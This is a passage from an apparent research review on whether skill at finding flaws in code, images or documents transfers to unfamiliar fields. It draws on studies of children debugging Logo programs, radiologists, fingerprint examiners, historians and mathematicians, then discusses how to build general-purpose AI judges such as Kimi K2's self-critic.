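Klahr and Carver designed such a study for debugging, published in 1988 as *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum*. They first observed two pilot courses without special teaching, in which pupils did not discover effective ways to debug by themselves. According to Kerslake's *The code is lava* (2023), they reported that without explicit instruction neither the pupils nor their teachers got beyond "the most meager debugging skills".

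The researchers then wrote a detailed model of how a skilled person debugs and turned it into a flowchart for the children to follow. The next table sets out the procedure, using invented examples: a program that draws a house and written directions to a friend's home.

| Step | In a Logo program | In written directions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with the goal | The roof points down instead of up | The visitor is on the right street but at the wrong end |
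| Describe the difference and suggest a cause | A turn probably goes the wrong way | A turn probably goes the wrong way |
| Use the structure to narrow the search | A separate part of the program draws the roof | The last three lines deal with that street |
| Find the faulty instruction | "Left 60" should be "right 60" | "Turn left at the church" should be "turn right" |
| Correct it and test again | Run the program | Follow the new directions |

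This procedure saves effort because most of the instructions never need checking. A child who does not know it has to check every instruction from the first line on, or make changes at random.

The pupils, in third to sixth grade, took two Logo courses totaling 48 hours over about six months. One course was on drawing pictures and the other on handling lists of words. Some pupils took the drawing course first and others took the list course first, so the researchers could see whether debugging skill carried over from one kind of program to the other.

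In the test outside programming, the children corrected written instructions for everyday tasks, such as arranging objects, sharing things out or following a route on a map. They corrected more of the errors after the courses than before. They were also more likely to use the difference between the intended and actual results to go straight to the relevant part of the instructions, and less likely to read through all of them.

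Of the studies with people, this one comes closest to testing whether learning to find flaws in code helps them find flaws in prose, and the result was positive.

### How far the result can be trusted

The sample was small, and De Corte and colleagues list no control group for the study. Children improve at such tests without any training. In Pea and Kurland's first experiment, the younger children who were not learning Logo raised their score from 46.8 to 67.4 just by being four months older and doing the task a second time. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake a gain of that size for transfer. The change in how the trained children searched is better evidence of transfer than their rise in accuracy, because age and practice are less likely to explain why their search changed in the way they had been taught.

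The training and the test were also alike. In *The Effect of Experience on Across-Domain Transfer of Diagnostic Skill*, Lee and Pennington (1993) note critics' objection that the study's training and transfer problems shared surface features. Logo programs draw by moving and turning a cursor called a turtle, and map directions tell a person to move and turn in the same way. Although following a map is far from programming in subject matter, both tasks have an ordered list of instructions, an intended result and an actual result that differs from it.

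An essay lacks most of these features. It has no intended result that a reader can compare with the actual one, and its mistakes do not produce a visible failure. The children in the test also knew that something had gone wrong, which critics often do not know. They had to find and correct an error but not decide whether there was one, so the test does not show whether they would have reported errors in correct instructions.

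No independent team appears to have repeated the transfer test. Carver and another colleague, Risinger, taught debugging to a second group of children and again reported success, but Carver had helped design the original curriculum. Kerslake wanted to replicate Carver's doctoral study, on which the 1988 paper drew, but could not get the appendices that contained many of the materials.

Kerslake instead designed an eight-week Python programming course for nine children that explicitly taught debugging. Some of the children used the taught strategies successfully but seemed overloaded by having to remember them while working. Others mostly relied on effective methods of their own. A third group never understood what the strategies were for and gave up on the final exercise. The course didn't test the children outside programming, but it shows that children can sit through debugging lessons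 without learning a procedure they could use anywhere.

Recent studies of older students are also limited to programming. Kerslake describes an experiment Michaeli and Romeike published in 2019, in which students debugged better after ten minutes of explicit instruction. The test followed in the same 90-minute lesson, and the researchers had not randomly assigned students to groups. In another study, Böttcher and colleagues taught university students to find a bug by repeatedly halving the part of the program where it could be. Fewer than 10% of the students used the method afterwards.

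### Programmers who troubleshoot circuits

Lee and Pennington looked for transfer to electronics, which seemed less like programming. They recruited eight graduate students who had programmed for almost ten years on average and eight graduate students of English literature who had never programmed. Neither group knew any electronics, and their average scores on the entrance exam for US graduate schools were similar.

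Each participant tried to find the faulty line in five programs and the faulty component in five electronic circuits. The researchers gave them the facts they needed, such as how each component should behave, and answered their questions. They then graded how each person searched, from 0 (testing components at random) to 3 (working out which components could have caused the difference between the expected and actual output).

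The programmers averaged 2.8 on both programs and circuits, while the literature students averaged 1.5 on both. The literature students could solve the problems, but they searched less efficiently and their sessions took about twice as long. When two graders disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade for a programmer and the higher one for a literature student, to avoid favouring the programmers.

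The shared-procedure view predicts this pattern. The programmers already had a way of searching, and it worked on circuits once they were given the facts. But Lee and Pennington did not train anyone, so their result is a correlation. People who reason methodically about faults may be more likely to take up programming and stick with it. Everyone also knew that each circuit had exactly one fault, so the scores measure how people searched rather than how well they told faulty circuits from sound ones.

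### General rules for troubleshooting

Wescourt and Hemphill (1978) had already tried to teach such a procedure directly. Their US military-funded study, *Representing and Teaching Knowledge for Troubleshooting/Debugging*, was written for the Office of Naval Research and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The armed forces needed technicians who could repair complex equipment, but new technicians often became competent only after long experience. Wescourt and Hemphill asked whether explicit instruction could save some of that time.

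Wescourt and Hemphill argued that troubleshooting has much the same structure in electronics, programming and everyday life. One of their examples is a friend who gets lost following your directions to your house. It is quicker to ask where the friend is phoning from and start with the steps near that place than to check the directions from the beginning. A decade later, Klahr and Carver tested children on similar reasoning.

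Wescourt and Hemphill identified four weaknesses in novice programmers. The novices tested their programs too little to discover the bugs, made poor use of a bug's effects to work out its cause, were too quick to try small and sometimes irrational repairs, and did not retrace their steps well when a repair failed. Wescourt and Hemphill gave some novices a short tutorial with general rules to correct these habits. Those who read it seemed to use some of the rules slightly more often than novices who weren't given it, but they solved no more of the debugging problems.

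The trial was small and had several flaws in its method, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also included only novice programmers. Wescourt and Hemphill thought the rules would apply in many technical fields, but they did not test whether someone who learned them by debugging programs could use them to find faults in a radio.

Their observations of experienced programmers give a reason for doubt. The experts' skill seemed to come from specific knowledge they had picked up from earlier bugs, some of it peculiar to the individual, and not necessarily from better general strategies than novices had. Kerslake describes a later experiment in which Gugerty and Olson had people debug a program in Logo, a language new to all of them. The experienced programmers were faster than the novices, which the researchers attributed to a better understanding of the program. On both accounts, much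 of an expert's debugging skill comes from knowledge of programs, which would not help with a circuit or an essay.

### The average effect of learning to program

The early null results no longer represent the research on programming as a whole. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 539 results from 105 studies. They measured each effect as the difference between the trained and untrained groups divided by the spread of individual scores:

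effect size = (average of trained group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect was 0.75 on tests of programming itself (near transfer) and 0.47 on tests of other skills, such as mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking (far transfer). If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average person who learned to program scored higher than about 68% of those who did not.

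Pea and Kurland's first experiment was too small to rule out such a benefit. With 16 programmers and 16 other children, a true effect of 0.47 would reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level only about a quarter of the time.

But 0.47 probably overstates the effect of programming. Effects were significantly smaller in studies that gave the control group some other form of teaching than in studies that gave it none, so part of the benefit seems to come from extra lessons of any kind, or from the attention and novelty they bring. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished.

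The average also combines many skills, and none of the main categories is finding errors in other people's work. A child can get better at geometry after learning to program without getting better at noticing that a paragraph contradicts itself. Literacy, which might seem closest to checking prose, was among the skills that benefited least.

### Training in statistical reasoning

Some of the best evidence that a general rule can transfer comes from teaching statistics. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Someone who applies the law after a superb first meal at a restaurant and a mediocre second one will suspect that the first was unusually good, while another diner might decide that the chef has become careless.

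After a brief training session, people gave more statistical answers, and better ones, to a wide range of everyday problems. Some had learned the statistical rule only from worked examples in one domain, yet they improved as much in domains where they had seen no examples. In another experiment, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course and asked for their opinions about sport, without mentioning the course. On some questions, students called near the end of term reasoned statistically more often than those called near the beginning.

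This is farther transfer than Klahr and Carver found, since a question about a restaurant looks nothing like a lesson on sampling. The rule is also relevant to critics, because drawing a conclusion from too few cases is a common flaw in essays and advice. But Fong and colleagues tested how people explained events, not whether they noticed the flaw in someone else's argument. Someone who avoids the mistake when thinking about a restaurant may still miss it in a confident report.

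Fong and Nisbett later trained people on examples from a single domain and tested some of them two weeks afterwards. Those tested after the delay still did better than untrained people in other domains, but their advantage had shrunk more there than in the domain of the examples. Tests given right after training can therefore overstate how general a skill will turn out to be.

### Training peer reviewers

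In *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004), Sara Schroter and colleagues studied a task closer to a critic's everyday work, reviewing papers for a journal. They randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* to a one-day workshop, a self-study package or no training. The reviewers assessed three papers, one before the training and two after it. Each paper contained nine planted major errors, such as a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

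On the first paper after training, reviewers who had used the self-study package found 3.14 of the nine errors on average, and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. The training helped reviewers catch about one more error, but they still missed about two thirds of the nine. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent.

Reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection after self-study (92%) or the workshop (84%) than without training (76%). Rejection was reasonable because every paper was badly flawed, but with no sound papers for comparison, the trial can't show whether the trained reviewers had become more discerning or merely harsher.

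These people already reviewed medical research, and both the training and the test used medical papers, so they did not have to apply their skill in a new field. The small, temporary gain suggests that a day's instruction is too little to change how people read, even when the test is close to what they were taught.

### Explicit teaching and a similar target

Explicit teaching is the clearest difference between Klahr and Carver's study and the early failures. Pea and Kurland left their pupils to discover a method, and most did not. But teaching also failed when it was a short text, as in the military study, or a single unit that students then ignored, as in Böttcher's. Klahr and Carver's pupils had months to use the procedure on their own programs, and this practice may have mattered as much as the flowchart.

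The new task also has to use the same procedure. Debugging directions takes almost exactly the steps the children had practised, but planning chores doesn't start with a fault to explain. Training in the law of large numbers seems to be an exception, because it transferred to problems that looked quite different. But the law is a single rule that people can apply with little knowledge of the subject, and most people already roughly understand it. Someone reviewing a clinical trial needs to know many rules, and enough medicine to see which ones the paper has broken.

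De Corte and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of teaching a procedure from the effect of showing people where else to use it. Two sixth-grade classes spent about 60 hours learning Logo with an explicit method for planning and debugging, and a third class learned no Logo. One of the Logo classes also took a short course on applying the method to arithmetic word problems. If only that class did better on unfamiliar tasks, the children would have needed practice in a second domain to generalize the skill. If both Logo classes did better, learning the method thoroughly in one domain would have been enough.

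The same design would work for studying critics of prose. One group would learn to debug programs, a second would also practise debugging written directions, and a third would spend the same time on other lessons. All three groups would review essays and advice, only some with planted errors, right after the course and again six months later.

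## Whether human experts find flaws outside their own field

The longest programming courses in these studies lasted only a year or two. People who find errors for a living practise for much longer, so if the skill transfers to unfamiliar material, the transfer should be easiest to see in them.

Comparing experts with other people can't show that the experts' training transfers, because nobody assigns people at random to become radiologists or historians. Besides their training, experts differ from students in age, schooling, motivation, and whatever led them to choose the work and succeed at it. Most of these differences should help experts on an unfamiliar test, so they could do better on one even if their training didn't help. A finding of no advantage is stronger evidence that training doesn't transfer, provided that the test was sensitive enough to detect an advantage and the experts'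 greater age did not hold them back.

### Radiologists and hidden figures

Nodine and Krupinski (1998), in *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, tested whether radiologists' experience finding small abnormalities in complicated pictures makes them better at visual search in general. Radiologists and laypeople searched for Waldo, a character hidden in crowd scenes in children's books, or for the name "Nina", which the caricaturist Al Hirschfeld hid in his drawings. There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups. On average, the radiologists took longer to search the pictures and to first look at a target.

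Both groups looked longer at targets they failed to report than at places they correctly passed over, so they apparently registered something without reporting it. Similarly, the activations of some language models contain information about errors that the models' answers leave out.

The handbook chapter *The Nature of Expertise in Radiology* cites the study to support the view that experts' skills do not transfer to other domains. A test with picture puzzles is limited support for such a broad claim, especially since a non-significant difference does not prove that two groups are equal.

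A later study compared doctors with one another, so differences in schooling are less likely to explain its results. Kelly, Rainford and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images*, tested 20 doctors in Ireland: five consultant radiologists, four trainee radiologists in their fourth year, and eleven junior doctors. In an earlier experiment, the more experienced groups had been significantly better at spotting a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Here they all looked for hospital symbols on three maps and an odd shape in three sets of geometric figures. Experience made no significant difference to their accuracy or eye movements.

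But the test was too easy to show much about accuracy. Everyone found the odd shapes, and the newest doctors found 5.83 of the six hospitals on average, so no group could have beaten them by more than 0.17. The groups had more room to differ in their eye movements. The consultants first looked at a hospital after 6.7 seconds on average and the newest doctors after 8.5, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

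*An expert advantage in detecting unfamiliar visual signals in noise* (2020) reports the opposite result. Ten radiologists and two groups of novices had to say whether a faint texture was present in a noisy image. The radiologists detected the textures at lower contrast than the novices in every condition, on both days of testing. They were no more inclined than the novices to say they saw a texture, so their advantage was in telling texture from noise. All the groups improved by the same amount from the first day to the second, so the radiologists did not learn faster. The study concludes that experience with medical images produces skills that transfer.

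The radiologists might also have been better at this before they trained. According to the review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, training programmes usually choose applicants by academic records, letters of recommendation and a short interview, none of which directly tests perception. But people with sharp eyes may be more likely to apply, or to stay. *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* presents evidence that a general visual ability may help people find nodules in chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists less susceptible to visual illusions* describes a finding by Radoslaw Wincza and colleagues that visual illusions fool radiologists less than other people, but that difference might also have existed before training. Researchers could settle this by testing trainee radiologists at the beginning and end of their training and comparing them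 with trainees in other branches of medicine.

The results are compatible if radiologists have, or acquire, greater sensitivity to faint patterns but no better method of searching a scene. A faint texture in noise is similar to a faint shadow on an X-ray, whereas Waldo is easy to recognise once someone looks at him. The texture test therefore measures nearer transfer than the search for Waldo does.

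### Fingerprint examiners and upside-down faces

Fingerprint examiners compare prints they have never seen before. Their skill could be a general ability to compare images, or it could depend on having seen thousands of other fingerprints. Searston and Tangen (2017), in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, tested examiners from four Australian police organisations on unusual fingerprint tasks and on upside-down faces. Like prints, faces vary naturally, but few people have any practice at telling them apart upside down.

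In the first experiment, 16 examiners with an average of 12.5 years' experience and 16 volunteers from a psychology course searched arrays of 40 images for the odd one out. This was a loop among whorls or a whorl among loops for fingerprints, and a man among women or a woman among men for faces. In the second experiment, another 16 examiners and 16 students saw two fingerprints or two faces for 0.4 seconds and judged whether they came from the same finger or showed the same person. The score for the second experiment is A′, a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

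| Task | Examiners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd fingerprint | 92.0% | 32.2% |
| Find the odd face | 73.6% | 60.9% |
| Match fingerprints at a glance | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Match faces at a glance | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The examiners did much better at finding the odd fingerprint, although this isn't what they do at work. Their skill therefore transferred to a new task with fingerprints, but largely not to faces, where neither of their leads was statistically significant.

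Searston and Tangen conclude that examiners' expertise has abrupt limits. The first experiment supports this, because the examiners' lead over the students shrank from 60 points with fingerprints to 13 with faces. But the 13-point lead may be real, since with groups this small a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. The examiners also spent nearly twice as long on the faces as the students did (21.7 seconds against 11.1), so any real lead might come from patience. The second experiment supports the conclusion less, because the examiners' lead with fingerprints was not significantly larger than their lead with faces.

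Skill can be correlated across domains without transferring. Fingerprint examiners who were better at matching fingerprints tended to be better at matching faces (a correlation of 0.52), and the same was true of students (0.51). Yet the examiners as a group, who averaged 11 years of practice, were hardly better with faces than students who had none. Researchers who looked only at the correlation might have expected training on fingerprints to help with faces. The correlation also isn't entirely dependable, since it was close to zero among the examiners in the first experiment.

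An examiner's skill has limits even within fingerprints. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* reports that examiners search efficiently for features useful for identifying a print, but not for less useful features or in scrambled prints. They seem to have learned where to look in a fingerprint and what to look for, rather than how to search images in general. This supports Blatz's objection to separating search from knowledge, because the examiners' knowledge directs their search.

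### Historians, fact-checkers and websites

Judging whether a website can be trusted is closer to criticizing written work than visual search is. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten historians, all with doctorates and university posts, with ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University on this task. Historians should be good at it, because they are trained to ask who produced a document, when and why.

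One task was to compare articles about bullying on the websites of two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looks like a scientific paper and advises schools not to single out any group of pupils as likely victims. It implicitly argues against programmes to protect gay pupils, who are bullied more than others.

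Another task was to assess an article claiming that higher wages, as in Denmark, would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The article's website, minimumwage.com, belongs to an organization that calls itself a non-profit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the website and the institute. The last task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine schoolchildren who sued the state of California over job protection for teachers.

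Wineburg and McGrew scored each person's conclusions. The table shows the average scores. The minimum-wage scores are from before the researchers prompted anyone to look for the site's backers.

| Task | Highest possible | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The College's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum-wage site | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
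| Funding of the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers succeeded mainly through what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page almost at once and opening new browser tabs to see what others say about its source. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. Within a minute and a half he had learned about the split from the Academy and returned to the article. He then recognised that its warning against singling out any group was aimed at programmes for pupils such as gay children, and said he would have missed this if he had read only the article.

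Most of the ten historians read the page from top to bottom, and only two read laterally, as the fact-checkers did. Seven commented on the page's list of references, which they took as a sign of quality. They also trusted the name, the logo, the web address ending in ".org" and the doctor's signature. Five would not say that the Academy was more reliable than the College.

### A failure of transfer or a difference in method

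The historians did apply their own method, asking who had written the article and what it was based on, but they looked for the answers on the page. This makes sense for a letter in an archive, where the historian may have little else to go on, or for a journal article that an editor and referees have already checked. But whoever runs a website controls its name, logo and references, so none of them is independent evidence. In the lawsuit task, one historian looked for a primary source, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three of the five minutes on a court document with no information about who paid.

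Method does not explain all the errors, though. At least two historians said that all the article's references were to professional or academic journals. Four of the ten led elsewhere, two to Yahoo News blogs, one to an online dictionary and one to a campaigning legal organisation. A reader could have noticed this without leaving the page. Another historian did try to read laterally but typed the site's name as two words, got a page of results from the site itself and gave up.

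Whether this was a failure of transfer depends on what should have transferred. The historians' habit of asking who is behind a document carried over from archives to websites, but their methods for finding out did not. Fact-checkers know which outlets are partisan, how companies push their pages up the search results, and how little non-profit status proves. Applying a general procedure requires this kind of field-specific knowledge, and the historians had less of it. Giving half the historians ten minutes of instruction in lateral reading would show how much of the gap this knowledge explains. If those historians then matched the fact-checkers, they would have been missing only that technique, whereas if they still did worse, they would be missing something that takes longer to learn.

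The study also lacks the comparison group a test of transfer needs. The fact-checkers were doing their normal job, so their scores don't show what happens to experts outside their field. The historians' scores might show this, but only if compared with those of equally educated people with no training in criticising sources, such as chemistry professors. The students were at least 20 years younger than the historians, yet the only significant difference Wineburg and McGrew report between these two groups was on the Academy's site.

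The scoring also favoured the fact-checkers' method, at least on the minimum-wage task, where only participants who traced the site to the public relations firm could get full marks. Learning who paid for an argument can give readers good reason to distrust it, but it doesn't identify an error. A participant who ignored the funding and checked the article's figures for Danish wages and prices might have found a real flaw and still scored zero.

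### Mathematicians checking proofs

A paper's author may influence how mathematicians assess it, although mathematicians have told researchers that they ignore the author because the name "would only be a distraction". In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians assessed six arguments that the researchers attributed to either a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate, and the supposed author affected how they assessed identical arguments. Perhaps they assumed that a colleague, but not a student, could fill in a missing step.

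Mathematicians disagree about whether proofs are valid even when the mathematics is elementary. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they checked purported proofs, and found that the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about the validity of even short ones. For a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus, and they disagreed substantially. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, but most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason other mathematicians gave for rejecting it.

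Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. This is the closest these studies come to testing people across specialisms, but both groups know undergraduate calculus, so the material wasn't unfamiliar to either. The applied mathematicians probably knew the same facts but had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out. They may also have been less willing to object to any argument. Responses to a single argument aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

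Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. They largely agreed about typical proofs but were divided over one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Many realised that colleagues might see these two cases differently. Mathematicians tend to notice false statements, so most of their disagreements concern gaps in the reasoning.

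A proper test of mathematicians outside their specialism would give number theorists and statisticians proofs from both fields, some sound and some with planted errors. The errors should include false statements as well as gaps, because a number theorist who objects to a gap in a statistical proof may only be applying the conventions of number theory. Experts' verdicts can also vary widely within a field, as clinicians' did on the medical exam answers in FindTheFlaws, so researchers would need to know how often statisticians disagree with one another before attributing a number theorist's verdicts to unfamiliarity.

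### Knowing when one is right

A critic in an unfamiliar field needs to know which of their judgments to trust. Psychologists study this ability as part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In a typical experiment, people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Someone who is usually confident when right and doubtful when wrong has good metacognition, even if they get many answers wrong.

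The difficulty is that people who are better at a task also find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers correct for this by asking how high a person's d′, or discrimination, on the task would need to be to account for their confidence ratings, assuming that they made perfect use of the available evidence. They call the result meta-d′ and compare it with the person's actual d′:

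metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

For example, if a person has a d′ of 2 but their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, their efficiency is 0.5.

An earlier meta-analysis of 19 experiments found that efficiency and similar measures correlated at about 0.55 between different perceptual tasks, such as vision and hearing, but at only about 0.09 between perception and memory. Many of those experiments were small, and some used different types of question for the two tasks. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues therefore tested 181 young adults on four tasks with the same format in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020). Participants chose between two answers to each question. The four tasks covered word pairs they had just learned, general knowledge, the number of dots in two circles, and sequences of letters and numbers held in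 mind.

Correlations in efficiency ranged from 0.28 to 0.69 across the six pairs of tasks, and five were statistically reliable. In some pairs, efficiency was correlated even though performance was not. This suggests that part of the ability to assess one's own answers is general.

The size of that part is uncertain. The researchers preregistered a different analysis and chose this one after collecting the data. When they calculated each person's efficiency separately, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and only two were statistically significant. Each task had only 40 questions, which makes individual scores noisy and lowers the correlations between them. Their simulations suggest that the more complex analysis is more reliable with so few questions, but the result still needs confirmation.

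*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025), a preregistered study, found that people's metacognition in different domains shared up to 15 to 20% of its variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4, even after controlling for cognitive ability. The correlation was lowest between the quizzes on nutrition and the global economy, even though they looked alike and were equally hard, so a general ability should have shown up most clearly there. Perhaps people judge their answers partly by how much they think they know about the subject, and they can be right about this for nutrition but wrong for economics.

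These results apply most directly to people checking their own work. Someone who has just answered a question can remember whether they guessed, hesitated or changed their mind. A critic of someone else's work sees only the finished product, where a guess may look as certain as a fact. People may also miss their own mistakes because the belief that caused a mistake also makes it look correct, a problem that does not affect an outside critic.

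Self-assessment still matters indirectly to a critic. A programmer who reads advice about paracetamol and realizes they don't know the maximum dose can look it up or leave the judgment to a pharmacist. One who doesn't realize this may approve a dangerous dose or object to a safe one. People who are more confident on one task also tend to be more confident on others. Mazancieux and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.39 between people's average confidence on different tasks, so a critic who is too sure of their objections in one field may well be too sure in another.

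Mazancieux and colleagues think their results support the idea that training people to assess themselves in one domain could improve their self-assessment in others. Correlations alone can't show that training has this effect, as the fingerprint examiners illustrate.

### How the experts' results fit the three views

If skill at finding flaws were general, experts would keep much of their advantage on unfamiliar material. The best evidence that they do is the radiologists' sensitivity to faint textures, but this is a basic visual ability that they may have had before training. The experts lost most or all of their advantage with hidden figures, upside-down faces and websites, as the subject-knowledge view predicts.

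The Waldo result is harder to reconcile with the shared-procedure view than the website result. On that view, experts search well everywhere and fail where they lack the facts, which fits the historians. But everyone knows what Waldo looks like, so radiologists with a good general search method should have had a clear advantage. The simplest explanation is that years of reading X-rays teach a search skill specific to X-rays.

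The programmers Lee and Pennington tested searched electronic circuits for faults well. But circuits resemble programs, as do the directions that Klahr and Carver's pupils corrected, because each has an expected result to compare with the actual one. A procedure for reasoning from a symptom back to its cause may transfer to anything that allows this comparison. Looking for a shadow on a lung relies less on such reasoning and more on recognition, which depends on having seen similar cases.

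Editors, auditors and lawyers would make a better comparison with AI critics than radiologists do, because much of their work is finding flaws in documents. Researchers could give these professionals, and equally educated people who don't check documents for a living, reports from an unfamiliar field. Some reports would be sound, and others would contain planted errors, including contradictions and missing cases to test how well people search and false facts to test what they know. If the professionals caught more of the contradictions but no more of the false facts, without raising more false alarms, that would strongly support the shared-procedure view.

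### A few fields or nearly all of them

People know a few fields in depth and little about most others. Large language models are trained on some text from nearly every field, so their failures and successes should be interpreted differently from a person's. Scientific American describes a 2026 test that gave AI systems problems from many areas of mathematics. The organisers paid experts to grade the answers, and some answers were still borderline for publication in a journal. Models can attempt problems from across a subject, but people usually have to divide the checking among specialists.

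This matters because, in the earlier model of a critic, the chance of catching a flaw is the chance of knowing the standard times the chance of examining the right place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code reviewer knows 10% of the standards needed to check medical advice and a language model knows 80%, and that training on code raises each one's chance of examining the right place from 50% to 80%. The reviewer's chance of catching a flaw in medical advice then rises from 5% to 8%, and the language model's rises from 40% to 64%.

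| Critic | Flaws caught before training | Flaws caught after training | Extra flaws caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | 0.05 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Language model | 0.40 | 0.64 | 24 |

The training improved both critics' searches equally, but a gain of three flaws in 100 would probably be too small to detect in a study of 16 reviewers. So weak results from people working outside their field don't show that a model would gain equally little. This argument assumes that training improves the search in every field, which the evidence from radiologists and fingerprint examiners gives reason to doubt.

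Models also have uneven knowledge, as o3-mini's poor results on American law suggest. But a person outside their field usually lacks the relevant facts, while a model may have them and fail to apply them. A reference sheet could therefore help the person much more than the model.

The selection problem mostly disappears with models. Researchers can copy a model and train one copy to find flaws in code, so that the two differ only in that training. They can't do this with people, so studies of models are a cleaner test of whether training transfers than any comparison of professionals.

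However, wide reading does not replace lateral reading. A model that has read about the American College of Pediatricians may recognise the name without leaving the page. But if a lobbying firm sets up an institute after the model's training data ends, a model that sees only the institute's article is in the same position as the historians who stayed on the website. It can see the abstract, the references and the official-sounding name, but it needs a search tool to find out who is behind the institute.

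## What the evidence implies for building one general-purpose overseer

A developer who trains a model to write programs, essays and health advice needs an overseer to decide which of the model's work to accept and reward. The developer could use a single judge for everything, with or without different help in each domain, such as reference answers, rubrics, tools or retrieved documents. The developer could also train a specialist judge for each domain and add a router, a program that chooses which specialist sees each piece of work.

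To catch the error in the earlier advice to combine paracetamol tablets with cold-and-flu sachets, an unaided judge has to remember that many sachets contain paracetamol. A judge with aids can look up the ingredients or use a checklist that includes double doses. A medical specialist may have met the same mistake many times in training, but sees the advice only if the router classifies it as medical.

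### One judge for every domain

A single judge makes sense if skill at finding flaws is general, or if the shared-procedure view is right and the model already knows nearly all the relevant standards. A single judge could also handle work nobody anticipated. The best evidence for this design is CodeScaler, where training on code improved a reward model's verdicts on chat. S2J is evidence against it, because training on mathematics alone made a judge worse at predicting people's preferences.

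Kimi K2, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, puts the idea into practice. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the same model writes answers and criticises them:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the developers train K2 on collections of preferences so that it can compare answers.
2. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request.
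3. Acting as the critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. Its preferences serve as the reward.
4. K2 also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and the developers use these attempts to keep updating the critic.
5. The updated critic ranks the next open-ended answers.

For example, if K2 writes two programs and only one passes its tests, the critic can learn to prefer that one. The report calls this "transfer learning" and claims that it improves the critic's judgement on tasks with no answer key.

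The report does not test that claim in isolation. It credits the whole method with improvements in creative writing and other areas, and K2 did well on open-ended benchmarks, with a win rate of 85.0% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. But that score also reflects K2's size, data and other training. To test for transfer, the developers could have frozen one copy of the critic after the first step, kept training another on code and mathematics, and compared the two on essays with planted flaws.

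Besides this critic, K2's developers trained a separate judge to detect factual claims with no support in the source material. They used programs to check instructions such as length limits, and another judge, with rubrics for each task, to decide whether an attempt to get past the model's safety training had worked. The whole system is closer to a judge with aids and some specialists than to one judge for everything.

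According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's next major report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general, coding and agentic work) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the teachers could do. The teachers carry out tasks rather than judge other models' work, so this doesn't test K2's claim about its critic. But it suggests that even a developer who wants a single model may find it useful to train skills separately first.

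In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the judge more adaptable. Their reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles suited to the request, then criticises and scores each answer against them. During reinforcement learning, it is rewarded when it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best in the data. In use, it can repeat this process many times and add up the scores, while a second model filters out poor attempts. The researchers found that judgements improved with more attempts.

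DeepSeek-GRM in effect writes its own rubric, so nobody has to prepare one for each domain. But that rubric can only include standards the model has learned. If it overlooks the paracetamol in the sachets, its principles for judging the advice may be no more specific than "be accurate" and "be safe". Its training data covered many kinds of requests, so its results don't show how well a judge trained only on code would do in other domains.

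Little is established about OpenAI's "universal verifier". In the summer of 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was using a system with this name in reinforcement learning. It described a language model that checks and grades another model's answers, using various sources to research them. If that is right, the verifier doesn't prove that one judge can cover every domain unaided, because it has a research tool. A claim of universality would also need recall and false-alarm rates in each domain, and a news report is no substitute for those.

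### One judge with help for each domain

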